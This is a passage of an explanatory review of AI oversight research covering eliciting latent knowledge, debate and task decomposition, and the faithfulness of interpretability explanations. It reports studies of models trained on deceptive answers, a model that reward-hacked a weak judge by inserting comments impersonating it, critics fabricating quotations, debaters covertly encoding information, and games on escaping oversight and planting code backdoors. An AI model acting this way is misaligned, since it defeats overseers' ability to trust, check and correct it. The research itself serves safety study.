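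Models can also contain information that their answers contradict. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) asked a Qwen model to infer bloggers' genders from their writing and selected 34 answers that were persuasive but wrong. A *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal values, recovered the right answer in 74% of these cases. But the researchers had fitted the probe to bloggers' true genders, and overseers facing a real ELK problem have no such labels. Training the model on its false answers mostly had the same effects on other tests as training it on true ones, so the model did not learn to be generally dishonest.

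*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that don't need labels for the hard questions. Some train a probe on easy statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, and apply it to harder ones. Others use no labels and look for an internal pattern that separates contradictory statements. These methods had worked well on standard datasets, but those datasets rarely contained anything more salient to the model than truth.

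The researchers added such distractions. In one test, the model had to identify the correct solution to a math problem from a prompt in which a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were accurate. Most methods detected the most prominent feature, such as a statement's political leaning, instead of the one the prompt was about. Combining several methods helped only partly. The diamond example carries a similar danger, because what a person believes may be more prominent in a model than what is true.

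*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with peer prediction, which scores each model's answer using other models' answers instead of a known correct one. The researchers trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, the experiment restored an ability the model had before the deception training, and the participants were copies of the same model, so it does not show what would happen if they all shared the same mistaken idea.

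*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a working kind of reporter, a language model that takes a network's internal values as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles uncovered misaligned goals in fine-tuned models without having trained on that task. The researchers could check those answers because they knew about the fine-tuning, but nobody could check the answer that matters in the diamond example.

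The evidence is also discouraging for training on questions much easier than the test questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that, across model families and sizes, training on one level helped less the further away the test level was. The benchmark questions all had known answers, so this was a milder test than one using questions that no person can answer.

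### Teaching people new concepts

Developers could enlarge the set of situations that people understand, rather than rely on the reporter to generalize. Christiano and colleagues first consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer thinks of only three others and sees nothing wrong. Training on the operator's label would penalize a reporter that imitates this observer. But a reporter could check all 100 weaknesses and still use only human concepts, so it would fail on an attack that no person could have thought of.

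AI assistants could help people discover and learn the missing concepts, so that people could plan and label attacks they would not previously have understood. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest, but they still see a problem with how much computation this would take. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If the same is true of the vault, the predictor will use knowledge that people and their assistants can't acquire with a similar amount of computation, and a reporter limited to the best human understanding will miss some attacks.

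A more speculative proposal, *imitative generalization*, searches directly for a better human world model. It has three steps:

1. Define a set of possible changes to how people model the world.
2. Train a model to estimate what people would predict if they adopted each change.
3. Choose the change that gives the most accurate predictions, and have people use it to label new situations.

This might find useful concepts faster than ordinary science would. But the world model that predicts best may not include familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". People who adopted it could predict the camera footage without being able to tell whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people who could inspect such a model might quickly recognize how its parts correspond to ordinary objects, but have no general procedure for confirming that a proposed correspondence is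 right.

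## Can debate and task decomposition make the details checkable?

Developers can also use AI systems to point an overseer to the part of an agent's work that determines whether the whole is right. The overseer then has to judge only that part.

Suppose an AI system calculates, in 1,024 steps, that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne truck. Each step uses the result of the one before. Step 700 adds two forces when it should subtract one from the other, so the conclusion is wrong. An engineer can check any single step in a minute, but checking all of them would take 17 hours.

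### Finding one false step

The engineer could use *task decomposition*, which splits the calculation into smaller questions. The first question is whether steps 1 to 512 are correct, and the second is whether steps 513 to 1,024 are correct, assuming the result of step 512 is correct. Assistant models keep halving the questions, and after ten splits each question covers a single step. The assistant that checks step 700 reports an error, and the assistants above it pass the report up. Each assistant needs to understand only a small part of the calculation, but together they have to check every step.

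*Iterated amplification* uses training to reduce this work. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes a cycle in which a model solves a task by splitting it into subtasks it can already do, and developers then train a new model on the results. The new model can take on larger subtasks in the next cycle. If the first model can check one step of a calculation, the second learns to check two, and the eleventh learns to check the whole calculation. Later models can also learn the mistakes of earlier ones.

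In *debate*, one model defends the calculation and a critic attacks it. The critic places the error in steps 513 to 1,024, then narrows the range to 513 to 768, then to 641 to 768. After ten choices, only step 700 is left, and the engineer settles the debate by checking it.

The engineer could also ask a single assistant for a *critique*. The assistant reads the calculation and reports that step 700 has the wrong sign. A false report wastes a minute of the engineer's time, but if the assistant misses the error, nobody else is looking for it. Debate and critique save the engineer so much time because a model has already found the false step.

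### The theory of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an enormous amount of time. The judge does this by judging a debate between two perfect players. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to inspect only part of the debate. The number of bits inspected grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length roughly doubles that number.

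These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that they compete rather than collude, and that the judge gets the last small question right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that AI systems are unlikely to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, however capable they become. It proposes a theory based on what systems can learn.

### When nobody can find the error

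In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people, dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Suppose the critic knows from a separate test that the bridge can't carry the truck, but can't find the mistake in the calculation. It has to guess ten times which half of the remaining steps contains the error, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the mistake at step 700. Otherwise the engineer checks a correct step and sides with the wrong model.

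Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably tell which, because anyone who could would also be able to factor the number, and that would take infeasibly long.

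The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. All the steps in an honest argument are right, but so are nearly all the steps in an obfuscated one. In some of the physics debates, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in steps that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own calculation is short.

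### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
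4. The prover splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly names the direction of that error, and loses points if it names the wrong direction. A similar rule applies in each round to inconsistencies between the estimate for a claim and the estimates for its parts.

Suppose a false claim depends on four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 75% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance, because the main claim requires all four. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and challenges its 75% estimate as too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time. Its average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, so the prover does not benefit from hiding the error.

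A dishonest estimator could try the same tactic against a true claim. If it gave each of the 1,024 steps in a correct calculation a 1/1,024 chance of being false, it could reject the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

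P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the 90 do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If exactly 15 are wrong, chosen at random, each of the 60 has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the claim is certain to fail, so ρ = 4. In the bridge calculation, one wrong step is enough. If that step is chosen at random, each step has a 1/1,024 chance of being the wrong one, so ρ = 1,024.

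An honest prover can win if it finds a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. The estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs toward rejecting claims, including true ones that nobody can support with a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker for mathematics and keeping debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They also corrected an error in their original definition of stability, and the July 2026 version of the proof uses the corrected definition given above.

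The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it requires the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this by having two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters debate questions about long stories. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training. But models this small may simply have been unable to do the task.

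*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. The first debater splits its claim into parts and states an answer to each. The second debater can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and wins if that is true. If it isn't, the second debater picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. In the drug example, if the claim of 60 supporting studies is false, at least 15 of them must be bad, so a study picked at random from the 60 has at least a one in four chance of being bad.

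With d rounds of splitting, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For three rounds with ρ = 4, that is 1/64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim had 90 parts, a full search over three rounds would cover 729,000 parts. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each question and doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn human judgments only by asking for them. Halving the bridge calculation gives ρ = 2 in each of ten rounds, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Debate therefore saves nothing over checking every step, unless the critic can find the error another way.

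### Judges who lack information

Many early experiments hid information from the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), two models debated questions about a short story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate.

Such experiments often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and note that debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. Some of the benefit therefore came from showing judges evidence they hadn't seen. Seeing new evidence would help an engineer who had only a summary of the bridge calculation, but not one who had the whole calculation and couldn't follow it.

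### Judges who lack ability

Elasky and colleagues tested the second situation. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a weaker judge, who could see both the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much the judge's score changed when a critic joined the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

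| Debater | Judge | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

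The first three pairs worked on programming and the last two on puzzles. In the pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In a later post that adds mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers say the judge must have a minimum level of ability. Five pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

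Critiques can help people as well. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to criticize code. For naturally occurring errors in model-written code, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless". They sometimes invented bugs, but people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

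Debate has also made human judges more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When weaker models were the judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant.

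Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used tricks such as jargon, extra length or subtle fallacies, verdicts shifted toward it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. The study included only debates in which the tricks had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick might have less effect.

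### Training against a weaker judge

A judge's verdicts matter most when developers train on them, because the agent can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

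The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But the stability came with drawbacks. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Even with limits, a critic facing an especially weak judge learned to fabricate quotations. Letting the first model reply made the judge more reliable, but both sides still used tactics the researchers did not want.

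The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting those that a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection made solutions more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. A reply to the critic helped further on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques made little difference. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

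### Larger differences in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds as the overseer becomes less capable relative to the model it oversees. They rated models on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. They then fitted lines to the models' results in four games and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were rated 400 points lower in general ability.

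| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Identify the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed between two debaters would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks. In the code game, stronger attackers won more often because more of their planted faults worked, not because the faults were harder to spot.

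The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Smaller differences in strength make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Three independent checks that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that success fell further for systems more than 400 points ahead of their overseers.

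### Does a hard judgment split into easy parts?

All of these methods assume that a hard judgment divides into parts that a weaker overseer can judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) argues that splitting a task is easier than solving it. In its experiments, models trained by iterated amplification learned almost as quickly as models trained on the right answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The experiments covered only tasks that the researchers already knew how to split.

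Real questions don't come with a known way to split them into subquestions. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), people designed the splits for science questions and refined them whenever a step failed. The gains came mostly from helping the model use long texts. This shows that splitting can help when there is too much information to handle, but it provides little evidence about whether splitting can replace expertise.

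Barnes and Christiano doubt that debate and task decomposition can always make the details checkable. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could support with steps a layperson could check. An engineer may distrust a bridge design because it resembles others that failed, but be unable to turn that experience into a list of simple claims. A model with concepts that people lack could have the same difficulty.

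Splitting a task can also remove the context that reveals an error. Suppose the company in the migration example gives ten assistants 1,000 records each, and one customer appears in two batches with different addresses. Each record is valid on its own, so every assistant reports that its batch is fine. A further question about duplicates would catch the problem, but someone has to think to ask it. Similarly, the features of the database in SpecBench worked separately but failed when they had to work together.

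Checking every step can still miss a flaw in the solution as a whole. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes solutions to science problems that avoid the reasoning the problems were meant to test. For example, a model may find a number by repeatedly halving the range of possible values instead of deriving it. Each halving is correct, so a step checker has no error to find. When researchers used such a checker to detect these shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one.

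True statements can also add up to a misleading argument. Barnes and Christiano address this by adding a question to each round about which answer the statements support, so that a debater can challenge the implication directly. This protects only the answer under debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can win with the correct answer while slightly biasing its reports to convey information about an unrelated matter. Each bias can be too small to make the debater lose, but the information accumulates over many rounds. They propose comparing reports across rounds to limit persistent biases, though this gives the judge more work.

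Anthropic (2023) described an alternative in which the judge evaluates the entire debate instead of a single disputed step. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take an extreme amount of effort to resolve and that others might be impossible to resolve.

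## When is an explanation of a network faithful to the network?

An overseer who can't judge a model's arguments could examine the network that produces them. Researchers try to explain such a network with a short algorithm. An algorithm can match the network's answers and still be the wrong explanation, because different computations can give the same answers. For example, "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)" are true in exactly the same cases. To find out which one a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it.

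### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and its explanation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. An intervention overrides a rule, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value. Let L be the network, which is the low-level model, and H the explanation, which is the high-level model. Two maps connect them:

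- The *state map* τ translates the network's internal values into values of the explanation's variables.
- The *intervention map* ω translates a change inside the network into a change to the explanation.

H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all its variables. On the left, researchers intervene on the network and then translate the result into the explanation's terms. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the explanation. Hardware equivalence compares two models on matching inputs, while causal abstraction also requires them to agree after matching changes to their internal values.

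Researchers have proposed several versions of this condition, and some translate interventions in the opposite direction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that many of these versions are cases of one rule, which requires that abstracting and then asking a question give the same result as asking the question and then abstracting.

### Swapping an internal value

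One example is a network that takes four numbers, a, b, c and d, and decides whether (a = b) matches (c = d). The answer is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The proposed explanation is that the network checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then compares the results. For the input 1, 1, 2, 3, only the first pair is equal, so the answer is false.

A small network for this task, adapted from one by Geiger and colleagues, starts with four units. They compute max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d) and max(0, d − c). Let p be the sum of the first two, which is the distance between a and b, and let q be the sum of the other two. The later layers compute

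output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

where 0 means true and any positive number means false. The state map τ counts the first pair as equal if the first two units are both 0, and does the same for the second pair.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes *interchange interventions*, which run a model on a "base" input but give some of its variables the values they would have on a different "source" input. Here the base is 1, 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, 6.

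| Run | First pair's units | Second pair's units | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | False |
| Source: 4, 5, 6, 6 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Base, with the first pair's units from the source | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | True |

The explanation predicts the last row. The swap changes the first pair from equal to unequal, so both pairs now count as unequal and the answer becomes true. Both original runs gave false, so the swap can't have worked by copying the source's final answer.

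One successful swap is weak evidence, so researchers try many and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. If true and false are equally common, guessing scores about 50%.

The small network scores 100% on whole numbers from 0 to 9. But for the input 0, 200, 0, 1, p is 200 and q is 1, so the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network answers false although both pairs are unequal. It makes this mistake whenever both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other, so no test on small numbers would reveal it.

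### Searching for the map

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), researchers trained a network on the pair-matching task and tried to match the explanation's variables to individual units, but the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was at most 73%.

They also introduced *distributed alignment search*, which rotates a layer's values so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of many units, swaps some of those coordinates, and rotates the result back. The network and the explanation stay fixed while training adjusts the rotation to make the swaps agree with the explanation as often as possible. According to Geiger and colleagues, a rotation was enough to reveal the three-step algorithm in the trained network.

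The rotation has the same role as a refinement map in hardware. Engineers write a refinement map from their knowledge of the design, but this training selects whichever rotation makes the swaps succeed.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function instead of only a rotation. They considered swaps whose values come from running the model on actual inputs. For these, they proved that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

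- The inputs form a countable set, as all finite pieces of text do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- At every layer, some set of internal values leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because a layer still distinguishes all inputs, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and place it in its own coordinate. The spare coordinates store everything else. After a swap, the map can compute the answer the algorithm would give and choose internal values from which the network produces that answer. The map itself therefore computes the algorithm, and the test succeeds however the network normally computes its answers.

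Sutter and colleagues found that such maps are often learnable in practice. They repeated the pair-matching experiment with a flexible non-linear map. With rotations, the IIA had dropped sharply in the network's third layer, which suggested that the equality checks were easier to find in earlier layers. With the non-linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the checks were. With the most complex map, the IIA exceeded 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

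They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose one. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect for untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the algorithm could still be matched to them, although less accurately after full training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

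Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network represents in a more complicated way, but if they allow any map, even a perfect score is almost no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Are linear maps safe?

A common reply is to keep the map linear. Geiger and colleagues note that linear maps have worked for many language-model tasks, and that later layers can use information more easily when it is in a simple form. In the experiments on names, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance during training, while the most complex map scored well throughout. Sutter and colleagues thought this intuitively favored linear maps, but could not justify the intuition formally.

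A second study, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), weakened this reply by showing that a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network. Suppose a network stores the subject's gender as g, which is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". It stores the coming verb's grammatical number as n, and writes a plural verb if n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. The network never uses g to choose the verb.

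We can define new coordinates z₁ = g and z₂ = n − 2g. This map is linear and reversible, since g = z₁ and n = z₂ + 2z₁.

| Run | z₁ | z₂ | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | 1 | −1 | Singular |
| "The woman" | 1 | −3 | −1 | Singular |
| "The man", with z₁ from "the woman" | 1 | 1 | 3 | Plural |

The map turns a difference in gender into a change in n, which the network would never make by itself, so the swap makes it look as if gender controls whether the verb is plural.

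Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists if one direction in the network's internal space separates the inputs and another controls the output. The inputs must also form tight enough groups, far enough from the point where the output changes. The researchers found such a map linking gender to verb number in the model Pythia-1b. This explanation is implausible, but they found the same problem with a plausible one.

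When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one to the tens column and get 91. If they used the carry from 18 + 11 instead, which is 0, they would get 81. Researchers found a linear map that produced such changes in Llama-3.1-8B's answers, which suggested that the map had located the carry. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map identified, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on those dimensions, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

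The two false explanations also differed from a true one in their geometry. In the true one, which described how the model matches a verb to a singular or plural subject, the inputs already lay in the region that produced the right verb. In the false ones, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Researchers who find a high IIA can therefore check whether ordinary inputs produce the effect without a swap, and whether the network still works when they delete the part in question.

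Restricting the map to rotations is safer, but Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Lorenz and Tull propose the stronger requirement that each rule in the explanation correspond to its own part of the network, not just produce matching results. They leave open how often real explanations would meet it.

### New inputs and simpler maps

Another reply is to require the explanation to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. Their earlier tests, which used new sentences but the same names, had not exposed the problem.

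Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that a map can connect to it. They argue that this alone doesn't make the algorithm a good explanation, because people usually want to predict what a system will do next. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and the explanation is that the child checks whether the two items are the same. Then the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child can't, the explanation was too general. They cite 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues in which using linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a model helped predict the model's behavior on unfamiliar versions of a task.

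Researchers can also penalize a map for its complexity. As Pythia's training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient, which fits the idea that the model was doing more of the computation itself. But researchers haven't agreed on how much added accuracy justifies a more complex map. An older debate about probes raised the same question, and Sutter and colleagues note that it was never settled. The score for an untrained network is at least a useful baseline.

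*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards, which it describes as partial remedies: giving each of the explanation's variables a separate group of network variables, penalizing maps that ignore real influences, and changing several variables at once. The last is useful because two variables may have a joint effect on the output that can't be found by swapping one at a time.

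In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work the same way, without naming the algorithm either one uses. They make many variants of each network, changing only parts that don't affect the task, and check whether the two groups of variants can be told apart by their internal values. On sentences like the one about the mango, similarity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them. An overseer might therefore study a small model in place of a large one, but would still need a faithful explanation of the small one.

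### Where an explanation holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find the best available map for the explanation.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
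4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They first tried this on a small language model trained to compute "(A and B) or C". They deliberately started with a poor explanation, that a certain location held the final answer, and this explanation had an IIA of about 78%. In one group of inputs, "A and B" was always false, so the final answer was C. The location apparently held C, which is certain to match the final answer only on those inputs. Repeating the procedure revealed the remaining steps and showed that the model computed "(A and B) or C", not the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

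The second test used a list of ten statements about people and drinks, followed by a question about one of them. The explanation was that Gemma-2-2B finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The explanation worked for the first three statements and the last one, but not for most of those in between. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features.

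The third test was meant to isolate what Llama-3.1-8B represents about the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. A high score within a group is informative only if the explanation predicts different answers there. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the map separated a few major languages but did not capture language in general.

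### How sure is the measurement?

Researchers often run a few thousand swaps and report one percentage. If they check the result as they go and stop when it looks good, the usual margins of error no longer apply. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with this by first defining what the percentage measures. Let Z be 1 if the network and the explanation disagree after an intervention and 0 if they agree. Fidelity is then

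F = 1 − E[Z]

where the average covers a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Asiaee then computes a *confidence sequence*, a range that is updated after every test. With 95% confidence, the true value stays inside the range at every point, so researchers can stop whenever they like. They can also concentrate on suspected failures, provided they reweight the results to match the original distributions.

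Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each version in the table kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The tests swapped each of those units with a probability of 50% or 10%.

| How Asiaee simplified the network | Fidelity, 50% swaps | Fidelity, 10% swaps | Tests needed to certify at least 90%, with 10% swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the units that varied most | 68.9% | 99.0% | 64 |
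| Merged units with learned formulas | 55.9% | 98.4% | 93 |
| Kept units at random | 52.1% | 95.4% | 249 |

All three versions could be certified at 90% with the milder swaps, but none could with the stronger ones. A certificate therefore means little unless it is reported with the severity of the interventions. Even a random half of the units was enough to pass the milder test.

In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee tested sets of components that researchers believe identify the right name in sentences like the one about the mango. In each test, Asiaee damaged the input, restored only those components to their original values, and measured how much of the original behavior returned. A set of 13 components recovered 97.2% of the behavior, and 102 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. A set of three recovered 96.4% and needed 110 tests. High recovery shows that a set can restore the behavior,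 but not that it is the complete mechanism.

If a linear map wrongly links gender to verb number, more tests will measure its success more precisely but won't correct the map. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score accurately from showing that the score captures the network's real causal structure, and the method does only the first.

### What a partly faithful explanation supports

Suppose the company in the migration example has an explanation of its agent's network. According to the explanation, an internal variable tracks whether a customer record is malformed, and the agent reports the record if it is. The explanation is right for all 9,960 well-formed records and wrong for the forty malformed ones. Tests on randomly chosen records would give a fidelity of 99.6%, and a sample of 300 would have about a 30% chance of containing no malformed records at all. The company could trust the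 explanation for well-formed records but would have learned almost nothing about the malformed ones, which are the cases it worries about. It would need to test those separately.

If the explanation holds only for an identifiable group of inputs, the overseer can rely on it there and check other cases directly. This requires a classifier that can tell the groups apart, even on inputs unlike those tested. Li's procedure also discards inputs that the network gets wrong, so it shows where an explanation accounts for the network's successes. An overseer looking for misconduct needs to know whether the explanation still holds when the agent fails.

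A mismatch can also mean that the network is wrong and the explanation describes what it should do. Geiger and colleagues point out that people may prefer a simple explanation to one that fits the network perfectly, because the simple one lets them call some of the network's states mistaken. In the pair-matching network, an exact explanation would include the exception for cases where one difference is more than 199 times the other. It would give the same wrong answer as the network on 0, 200, 0, 1, much as the Vortex engineers' reference model matched their circuit after they copied the circuit's bug into the model. The simpler explanation has lower fidelity on such inputs, but the error shows up because its answer differs from the network's.

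## What can monitors of activations and written reasoning miss?

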